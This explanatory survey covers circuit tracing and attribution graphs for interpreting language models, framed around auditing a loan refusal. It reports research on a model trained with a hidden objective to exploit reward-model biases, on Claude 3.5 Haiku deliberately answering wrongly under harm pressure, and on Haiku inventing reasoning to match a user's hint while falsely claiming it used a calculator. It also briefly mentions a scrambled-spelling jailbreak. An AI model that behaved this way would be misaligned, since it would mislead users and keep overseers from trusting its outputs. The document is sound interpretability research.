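This table is not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because the models differ in size and depth and the prompts are different too. Zhuo and colleagues used 100 prompts for which the model predicted the next token correctly with a probability below about 82%, and they excluded common tokens and any token that had already appeared in the prompt. The probe-prompting figures come from five short factual prompts, such as one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Even among those five, with the same model and CLT, the replacement score for the whole graph ranged from 0.63 to 0.73.

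A CLT can also get a better score by using more features. One of the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained for comparison used JumpReLU, as Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs did. It missed 32% of the variation in the MLP outputs, more than any of the others, but had the second-highest replacement score, 0.589. It had 452 active features per token where most of the others had 360, which gave influence more routes that avoid the error nodes. The safest comparisons are between methods tested on the same model and prompts with the same number of active features. In such a comparison, sharing the budget of active features across layers raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617, which still leaves more than a third of the influence starting at error nodes.

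Most of these scores are also for whole graphs, which people don't read. When Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for the "International Advanced Security Group" acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.58 with 27. Grouping features also lowers the scores. Probe prompting sorts features into labeled groups by their responses to a set of test prompts, and every feature left out of the groups counts as an error, so its scores drop from 0.70 and 0.90 to 0.54 and 0.83.

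Keeping the most influential features may not be the best way to choose what to show, either. In one test, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* amplified features associated with Facebook while the model answered a question about another company, to see if it would name Facebook's founder instead. Amplifying the one, three, five or ten most influential features failed at every strength tested, and only amplifying the full set of 67 worked. When the other company was Alibaba, amplifying the single most influential feature led the model to write about Alibaba's founder. The top features seemed to be about answering questions in general, with the information about whom to name spread over the weaker ones. The test used only one set of prompts, but if the same happened with a loan refusal, the pruned graph might show that the model was making a credit decision and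 leave out the reason for the refusal.

### Where the gaps are largest

Average scores on ordinary text may overstate how well the method works on the outputs that most need an audit. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for password-stealing software. The user had scrambled the request's spelling and capitalization to get past the model's safeguards, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features for refusal at the start of the answer but couldn't trace them back to anything in the request. They don't find this very surprising, since the CLT's training data included little such text. But people who try to manipulate a model often write strange text on purpose, and an auditor can't investigate only the normal-looking prompts.

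Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity is the reason for the output. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known names suppress them. To explain why the model made something up about a person, a researcher needs to know what switched the "can't answer" features off, but the graph omits those features because they are inactive. Neither of the two scores reflects this omission. A researcher who suspects a particular inactive feature can add it by hand. Otherwise, Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing two similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that are active in at least one of them. For the bank, this would mean finding a similar applicant whom the model approved.

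### Why the model attended to a particular token

A graph can have excellent scores and still omit the step that explains the output. When a text mentions visits to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Haiku completes it with "Sally". The original kind of graph correctly links features for "Sally" at the first mention directly to the output, but doesn't show why attention heads picked out that token. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model chose 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found the graph "essentially useless" for many prompts like these.

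On a loan file, such a graph might show that a missed payment from six years ago led to "deny". If the model attended to that payment only because of the applicant's surname, the graph would not show the surname's effect, because that effect runs through the attention pattern, which the method treats as fixed.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, worked out how to explain the pattern. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing two residual streams, one at the position that receives information (the query side) and one at the position that might supply it (the key side). Leaving aside some details of how models track word order, the score is

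score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the two streams and W combines the head's query and key matrices. An SAE can rewrite each stream as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error term. Multiplying out the two sums gives one number for every pair of terms, and these numbers add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues call them QK attributions. With 100 active features on each side there are already 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort them by size and look at the largest.

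This explains a position's score but doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets. The head turns its scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to *e* raised to the score, so each position's weight also depends on the other positions' scores. Suppose a head can attend only to the postcode and the income, and both have a score of 2. Each gets half of the attention. If the income's score drops to 0, the postcode's weight rises to 0.88, although its own score hasn't changed. The auditor would have to look at the income to find out why the model attended to the postcode. QK attributions contain the necessary numbers, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the important cases of this kind.

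Kamath and colleagues also had to work out which heads were responsible for each edge of the graph. Between two transcoder features that are many layers apart, information can travel through one head or a chain of several, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. They avoided this by using SAE features at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. But without transcoders, the effects that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt under study.

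These tools help explain the "Sally" graph. The attention heads that copied "Sally" attended more to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of those heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. They had to remove the features from 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads take over when some stop attending. When they held attention fixed in the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

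The older graphs also left out part of how Haiku checks the color of a banana. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits and another set does so when it doesn't. They had expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the color in the question. The features that these heads read at "banana" were similar in both cases, with no difference that would explain the two answers. The difference was in which heads carried the information, which the older graphs don't record. Changing the color features on the query side of these heads was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No".

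By comparison, the war question was only partly solved. The relevant heads attend to a "correct answer" feature on 1945, and do so more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. But the researchers couldn't explain in any depth how that feature became active on 1945, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. An auditor could therefore learn that the model chose B because it had marked B as correct, but little about how it had come to do so.

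### Replacing attention with something easier to read

Lorsa, introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), is meant to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. It is a large set of small attention heads trained to imitate an attention layer. Only a few heads are active at each token, and each writes in a single direction, much like a feature. Applied together to a two-layer model, Lorsa and transcoders gave a clear graph of the kind of copying in the "Sally" example, but the model was too small to do anything more interesting.

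The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since built what it calls Complete Replacement Models, which combine the two types of substitute. The version for Qwen3-1.7B is part of a release dated April 2026 on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that a user can click on an attention node in one of these graphs to see which query and key features contributed most to its attention, which is more convenient than adding that information afterwards. But a substitute for attention makes errors too. Kamath and colleagues tried one of their own and found that errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph, so they chose SAEs instead. Explaining attention with a substitute might therefore leave an auditor with a less complete explanation of everything else.

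A third approach is to reproduce only the attention pattern. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* describes training one transcoder for the queries and one for the keys. Most positions score so low that their attention weight is practically zero, and differences among these low scores don't affect the output. A dictionary trained to reproduce every query and key accurately would waste most of its capacity on these differences, so the training rewards only what affects the pattern.

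Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for small groups of directions in which queries and keys line up to produce high attention scores. In large language models, they found groups for categories and groups for binding, which is how a model keeps track of what belongs to what. In a joint loan application, binding would determine whose debts the model connects with whose income.

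Researchers can also change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses extra training to make attention sparse. In a prompt that required the opposite of "large", the researchers could trace a few heads' attention to key features for "large" and "opposite", and show that the same heads turned "large" into "small". This could help a bank that is still choosing a model, but it is less useful for auditing a loan refusal that has already happened, because the retrained model isn't the one that made the decision.

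### A model that withheld correct answers

The most detailed use of attention tracing so far concerns a behavior that an auditor might want to explain. If a user states an intention to do harm and then asks a multiple-choice question, Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports tests of this "harm pressure" on 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly without a harmful statement, but only 48.1% with one, about the same as guessing. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

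The researchers found that in about 93% of cases, the harmful statement didn't change which answer the model internally marked as correct. The "correct answer" feature was weaker than before but still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. However, the heads that normally fetch the correct answer had often stopped favoring the right option, so the researchers rejected the explanation that these heads still fetched it and a later layer swapped it for the wrong one.

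Using QK attributions, the researchers traced the likely cause to a query-side feature that is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, which they call "refuse and redirect". This feature lowered the attention score when features for harmful phrases were present on the key side. It hardly interacted with the "correct answer" features, which the researchers had expected it to work against. In one of the answer-fetching heads, its interaction with the harmful-phrase features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The usual signal favoring the correct answer remained, but this interference often left the wrong option slightly ahead.

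Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads was enough, which is good evidence that the effect runs through attention. A graph with fixed attention would probably have left this effect out and traced the wrong answer to the letter next to it, as in the question about the war.

The key side is less clear. If the explanation were complete, suppressing the "harm detection" feature on the correct answer should also have solved the problem, but it didn't do so consistently. Making the wrong answer look more harmful did raise accuracy, to 81%. The team suspects that the model detects harm using many features across many layers, so suppressing one isn't enough. SAE-style errors may also be involved, since the part of the residual stream that the features failed to capture also interacted with "refuse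 and redirect" in ways the team hadn't worked out.

The 93% accuracy after the intervention slightly overstates how useful the result is for auditing a single answer. Under harm pressure, Haiku got about 62 of the 129 questions right without the intervention and about 67 wrong. With the intervention, about nine were still wrong. If it didn't spoil any right answers, it corrected about 58 of the 67 wrong ones, so roughly one wrong answer in seven had some other cause or needed a stronger intervention. An auditor would have to run the test on the disputed answer to find out whether it was one of those exceptions.

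## Whether the trace shows the model's own mechanism

A substitute for part of a model can reproduce that part's output through a different computation. Suppose the bank's model guesses the applicant's ethnicity from her postcode and refuses her because of her ethnicity. In the CLT's training text, poor districts and districts with many immigrants may overlap so much that a single "poor district" feature reproduces the MLP's output almost perfectly. The graph would then wrongly show a refusal based on poverty, even if it had very few error nodes.

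Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training text might have learned a different function from the original model's. They call the match between the CLT's mechanism and the original model's "mechanistic faithfulness", and test it by changing the original model's internals and checking whether the trace predicts the effects.

### Changing the model to test the trace

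In the toy graph of the refused loan, "poor district" (F1) had a strength of 4, "likely to default" (F2) had a strength of 3, and the logit of "deny" was 3. If the auditor halves F1, the graph predicts

F2 = 2.0 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8

deny = 1.8 × 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.16

If the original model's logit falls to about 2.2, she has some evidence that the model reached "deny" by this path. If it stays at 3, the model either used another path or compensated for the change.

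The original model has no features to turn down, so Ameisen and colleagues change its MLP outputs instead. They calculate what the feature writes to each layer, scale it up or down, and insert the altered MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. Within that range, they hold the outputs at these precomputed values. Otherwise they might count the same effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. After that range, the model runs normally, except that they keep the attention patterns from the original run. These tests therefore can't detect effects that run through attention patterns, like the one Anthropic found when Haiku withheld correct answers.

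Some of the predictions are almost certain to hold. With attention fixed, the direct edge from F1 to F2 is a product of known vectors, so suppressing F1 will nearly always weaken F2 as predicted. A stronger test is whether the weaker F2 then lowers the logit of "deny", which would be an indirect effect of suppressing F1.

Ameisen and colleagues could usually confirm the effects they expected in their case studies, but they describe this validation as very coarse. They typically changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layer ranges, used the range with the largest effect, and checked only the direction of the result. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if it had added 6 to 6, but Haiku answered 91.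 An auditor who chose the layer range after seeing the results could probably find one that supports her explanation, so it would be better to fix the range beforehand.

### How well the predictions hold up

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically, on 20 prompts. They switched off every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph predicted for each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no real effect, or the reverse. A feature's influence in the graph was also a better predictor of how much removing it would change the model's output than its direct edge to the output or its own strength.

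This is fairly good evidence that the graphs lead researchers to the right features, but weaker evidence about any single edge. Because influence is calculated without signs, the test doesn't check whether one feature strengthened or weakened another.

A more demanding test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers make the same change in both models at one token position and then compare the effects layer by layer. If r is the resulting change in the original model's internal vector and p is the change in the local replacement model's, the usual measures are

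cosine similarity = (p · r) / (‖p‖ ‖r‖)

normalized error = ‖p − r‖² / ‖r‖²

One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means that the two changes point about 37 degrees apart. That difference in direction would leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even if p had the best possible length, so at this layer most of the error comes from direction and very little from length.

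The discrepancies compound over the following layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the size can end up badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size come from the frozen divisors used in normalization. When a change makes the original model's vector longer, the model divides by a larger number, which dampens the change, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number.

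Larger CLTs leave less of the computation unexplained, but in these tests they predicted the direction of changes slightly less accurately than smaller CLTs did, and they made larger errors in predicting the size. An auditor therefore can't assume that a CLT with a better replacement score is also more faithful. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as accurately as CLTs, although in the largest versions their errors built up slightly faster.

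In the loan case, short stretches of the trace therefore deserve more trust than long ones. The path from a postcode feature in an early layer to "deny" may cross dozens of layers, and the predictions are least reliable over that distance. The auditor could test each step separately, but she would show only that each step can happen, not that the postcode's effect reaches the output.

Ameisen and colleagues hoped that later work would train CLTs directly for faithfulness. Anthropic's team may not do that work, since Lindsey reports that its priorities have shifted substantially from fully decomposing models to research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

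### A task that researchers had already worked out

Another way to check the method is to use it on a computation that researchers already understand. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. They found a set of MLP neurons that together promote later years and suppress earlier ones, with a cut-off that depends on the year in the prompt.

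Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to find this mechanism with a CLT in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Its researchers trained a CLT with 589,824 features for GPT-2 small and built a graph for the 1711 prompt. They then measured how the most influential features affected the logit of each possible end year, for about 100 start years.

The graph contained relevant features. Several are active just before the larger numbers in a sequence, and one even responded to a date in Roman numerals. But the features didn't fit the known mechanism very well. The one with the strongest edge to "18" mainly promotes end years above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another affects the output only for start years from 1706 to 1714, and a third only for 1711, which looks more like a memorized special case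 than a comparison. One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promotes even numbers after an odd start year; in ordinary text, it is most active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

When measured, many features affected the output differently from what the passages where they were most active suggested. This is a problem for auditors because researchers usually rely on such passages to label a graph.

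Goodfire suggests that selecting features from a single prompt may have let in distractors, and that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. This is plausible, but it doesn't help someone auditing a single decision, who has only one prompt to explain. The 2023 study's circuit might also look cleaner partly because the study selected neurons using many prompts, which could leave out special-purpose machinery that GPT-2 uses for 1711. Goodfire reports no interventions on its features, so the replication doesn't show which description is closer to what the model does.

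### Why a trace can pass its tests and still mislead

CLTs can skip steps that the model takes, as with the loop of Copenhagen and Denmark features. Ameisen and colleagues accept this risk in return for shorter paths. An auditor could build a second graph with per-layer transcoders and look for steps that the first one lacks. But per-layer transcoders are also substitutes for parts of the model, so she would still have to test any extra step in the original model.

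A CLT may also divide concepts differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became narrower as the CLT got larger. This is called feature splitting. In a related problem, absorption, a general feature is inactive on cases that a more specific feature covers, so a feature for US cities might cover all of them except New York and Los Angeles. If one notorious postcode has its own feature, "poor district" might be inactive for an applicant who lives there, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the district's poverty played no part.

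Grouping related features by hand mostly gets around splitting, but it takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes two applicants harder to compare, because their files may activate different members of the same group. Smaller CLTs have broader features but capture less of the computation. "Matryoshka" SAEs may help because they learn broad and narrow features together.

Suppressing a feature can also mislead an auditor, because components that were inactive in the original run may become active and dampen the change. The auditor might suppress "poor district", still get "deny", and decide that the district was irrelevant, when a backup took over only because she intervened. Such strong compensation seems to have been uncommon in the test on 20 prompts, where few features with a large predicted influence had no effect. However, Ameisen and colleagues held attention fixed,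 so one attention head couldn't take over from another, as Kamath and colleagues suspect happened in the "Sally" experiment. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that a mechanism may be worth identifying even if the output would be the same without it, since models often use several mechanisms in parallel.

Researchers often have to do more than set a feature to zero to get a visible effect. They set it to the negative of its original value, or to several times that negative value. In the acronym graph, reversing the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the output, and the researchers had to set it to −5 times its original value to get a clear effect. They think this is because each feature captures only part of the mechanism.

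*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with such large changes. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task on their own but toward an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so ordinary features may well behave more simply. Still, a feature's effect at −5 times its strength is only indirect evidence of its effect in the original run.

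Finally, more than one circuit can pass the same test. Suppose the bank's model has one feature for low income, one for high debt, and a later "reject" feature that becomes fully active if either of them is active. When "reject" is active, the logit of "deny" is 3 above that of "approve", and otherwise the two are equal. The applicant has both a low income and a high debt. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by removing everything else, to see whether the circuit is enough to produce the output, and then by removing the circuit, to see whether the output disappears:

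| Proposed circuit | Gap with only the circuit | Gap without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| income → reject → deny | 3 | 0 |
| debt → reject → deny | 3 | 0 |

Both circuits get perfect results, but they imply different reasons for rejecting the applicant. As with changes to the loan file itself, the auditor will discover the overlap only if she thinks to remove both features together. An attribution graph does better because it includes both features as inputs to "reject", but it doesn't directly show that either one alone would have been enough.

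Test results can also depend on how researchers remove parts of the model. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the method.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research has a broader problem with false findings. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain responses because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Similarly, SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives. They also want researchers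 to check whether the evidence could single out one explanation at all, a property statisticians call identifiability. For the bank, testing against alternatives would mean comparing "poor district" with "district with many immigrants" on postcodes where only one description is true.

### Tracing through the model's own neurons

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by tracing the model itself instead of a substitute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces outputs in Llama 3.1 8B through the model's neurons, so the trace has no reconstruction error and no error nodes. Neurons had done poorly in earlier comparisons, partly because researchers used the vector that the MLP writes to the residual stream. The paper instead uses the activations of the neurons inside the MLP, before the MLP mixes them into that vector. This change alone made the circuits about 100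 times smaller.

The main benchmark tests subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, the researchers ranked neurons by their contribution on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. If m is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, the score is

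faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

The researchers removed neurons by setting each one to its average activation. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, and removing them nearly eliminated the model's preference for the correct verb. SAE features needed circuits of roughly the same size. The connections were less compact. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

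A graph without error nodes can still make wrong predictions. The method calculates the edges by holding attention patterns fixed and treating each neuron as linear near its current input. Llama's neurons contain a function called SiLU, which multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1, and the method freezes σ(x) at its recorded value. If x is 2, SiLU gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. If an intervention elsewhere lowers x to −1, the frozen version predicts −0.88, but the real function gives −1 × 0.27 = −0.27. The auditor still has to run interventions, but she runs them on actual parts of the model.

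The paper also traces how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a question that Anthropic had traced in Haiku with a CLT. The neuron trace contained 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength altered Llama's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, Llama named the capital of a different state.

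This agreement between different models and methods is a good answer to the worry about non-unique circuits, at least for the broad steps. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers already knew Anthropic's categories when they picked the 23 neurons. It is also little help to an auditor who needs finer distinctions, such as between a poor district and one with many immigrants.

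The traditional objection to interpreting models through their neurons is that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) answer it by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In Llama, for example, one neuron adds the name "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

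Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So an auditor could read the parts of such a computation but couldn't expect to find one neuron whose removal would reverse the decision.

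Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reached similar conclusions about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one clearly dominant role. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its written description recovered 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair. But some neurons have several meanings, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

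Some researchers go further and question whether MLPs need dictionaries at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but thinks it would cause too much interference in the neurons. If that is right, transcoders add reconstruction errors to separate features that were mostly separate already.

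Using neurons means having more units to read. In the test by Tigges and colleagues, keeping the strongest 7.8% left 320 neurons per token in each layer, whereas the CLT for Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token in all layers combined. The problem also gets worse as models get larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold.

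The labels may also need more work. The automatic description of the "John" neuron covers when the neuron activates but doesn't mention the name, so an auditor who relied on it would miss what the neuron contributes. The Dallas graph became readable only after people cut it from 257 neurons to 23. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* acknowledges that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Keeping only the strongest neurons would shorten the graph, but a 2.9% rise in loss is an average over a lot of text. When "deny" and "approve" are almost equally likely, the weak activations that the auditor discards could have determined the decision.

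## What traces of particular outputs have shown

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) contains the best-known traces of single outputs. It covers ten behaviors, nearly all of them in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust the labels to suit the results.

### A question with a step in between

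Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The output alone doesn't show whether it worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training text.

The graph contains two routes from Dallas to Austin. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with a "say a capital" group to activate "say Austin". In the shorter one, features for Dallas feed features for Austin directly.

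The researchers then suppressed each group in the original model. Without the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named the capital of another state. Without the "say a capital" features, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. In the most convincing test, the researchers traced the same question about Oakland and put the California features from that graph in place of the Texas features. Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some required activating the substituted features more strongly.

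Lindsey and colleagues didn't work out how much each route contributed to "Austin". The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but Haiku might still have produced "Austin" through the shortcut alone. They found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they studied.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after "grab it", where features for the rhyme had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Haiku wrote any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to write most of the line before choosing a last word that rhymed and made sense.

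When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Changing the same features at other positions had no effect. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted "like" through a group of features for comparisons, but the researchers needed a separate graph to find this. A graph treats the earlier tokens as given, including those the model wrote itself. If the bank's model writes three paragraphs before "deny", the graph for "deny" won't show why it wrote them, so the auditor may need dozens of graphs for one decision.

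The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, the graphs can't show whether Haiku didn't plan or the CLT lacked a feature for the planned word.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

In the most important case for auditing, the trace contradicts the reasoning the model wrote out. A user asks Haiku for a calculation that involves multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and says they worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine, at least not directly, but it writes a step-by-step derivation in which the cosine is 0.8 and multiplying by 5 gives 4.

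In the graph, the 0.8 comes from the user's answer. Features for the 4 in the hint and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 activate features for dividing by 5, which lead to 0.8. Haiku therefore worked backwards to a cosine that would produce the user's answer, while its text presented the cosine as the starting point. If the angle is in radians, the true value is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so someone who checked the step with a calculator might well have accepted it.

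The interventions supported this account. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the number in the hint, the derivation consistently arrived at the new number. For comparison, they gave Haiku a problem it can solve, which required the square root of 0.64. The graph for that problem shows Haiku computing the square root of 64, which matches its text. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Haiku second-guessed itself somewhat but always reached the right one.

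An auditor could have discovered much of this without a trace, by rerunning the prompt with different hints and seeing that the answer follows the hint. The trace also shows that the model derived the cosine from the hint, through a division that appears nowhere in the text. In a loan decision, a trace could show that the model chose a debt ratio to fit a manager's comment, not just that the comment influenced the verdict.

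Lindsey and colleagues couldn't explain why Haiku used the hint. They suspect that features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were involved, but the answer probably lies in what the model attended to, which they hold fixed in their graphs. They also point out that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear idea of what they would find. An auditor who didn't suspect the hint would have had a harder job.

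The researchers also gave Haiku the cosine problem without a hint, and it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku was apparently guessing. But the graph leaves out some of the model's computation, so the researchers can't rule out that a calculation happened there.

A written explanation can also be wrong without any pressure from the user. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had correctly added 36 and 59, it described the usual school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph instead shows one path estimating the size of the sum while another looks up the last digit of 6 + 9. The researchers think the explanation differs from the computation because a model learns to explain addition from people's explanations but learns to add through a separate process. So a trace that contradicts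 a model's stated reasons doesn't necessarily mean that the model was hiding something.

### A model with a hidden objective

The same paper includes traces of a model that other Anthropic researchers had trained to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders used in training, without revealing that it was doing so. The training text included fictional documents that described the graders' supposed biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they included chocolate.

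Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features for this model and found one feature that represents these biases. It was active on all 100 short questions they tried when the questions were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one without that formatting. An auditor who checked only whether the feature was active would therefore learn almost nothing about which answers it had influenced.

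Researchers used graphs and interventions to trace particular outputs of a model. When asked for a one-line poem, the model added a rhyme about the task itself. In the graph, the bias features and some poetry features jointly activated features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. In another case, the model listed some top law schools and then changed the subject. Across 50 samples, it told the user to call 9-1-1 about crimes in 42% and encouraged the user to vote in 56%. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

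The third trace is less clear-cut. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but only a weak path led from the bias features to that answer. Stronger paths came from features for herbs and other recipe ingredients, probably because training had directly rewarded the model for adding chocolate. But pushing the bias features below zero changed the answer to "vegetables". The hidden objective therefore contributed little to the output but may still have determined the answer, although such a strong intervention could exaggerate its role. If the bank asks whether a hidden objective "caused" a refusal, measuring the objective's contribution and testing the effect of removing it can lead to different answers.

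The researchers knew the objective before they began. The CLT's training text also included the fictional documents about the biases, which probably helped it learn a feature for them. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether their method could find subtler goals that no document describes.

### About one prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They say this is hard to quantify precisely, and they don't report the number of prompts or define "satisfying". Because the researchers chose which prompts to try, the share for disputed loan decisions could be higher or lower.

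The published cases come from the quarter of prompts where tracing succeeded, and the researchers call them "undoubtedly a biased sample". The individual findings are still credible. The California swap, for example, is good evidence about the Dallas prompt however many other prompts failed. But ten selected successes are very weak evidence of how likely a trace is to work on the next output, and an auditor has to explain whichever output someone complains about. If a quarter of the bank's refusals gave a satisfying trace, three in four refused applicants would get no explanation.

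Researchers also select what to include within each graph. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They marked some nodes of interest so that pruning wouldn't remove them, and merged the error nodes at each token position into one. Both choices make a graph easier to explore, but they give the person drawing it more discretion.

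For the same reason, a trace that finds nothing suspicious isn't very reassuring. Lindsey and colleagues say that such a result would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a hidden consideration shaped a refusal. Suppose also that a trace would reveal it a quarter of the time if it existed and would never raise a false alarm. After a clean trace, the chance is

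0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16

so it has fallen by only four percentage points.

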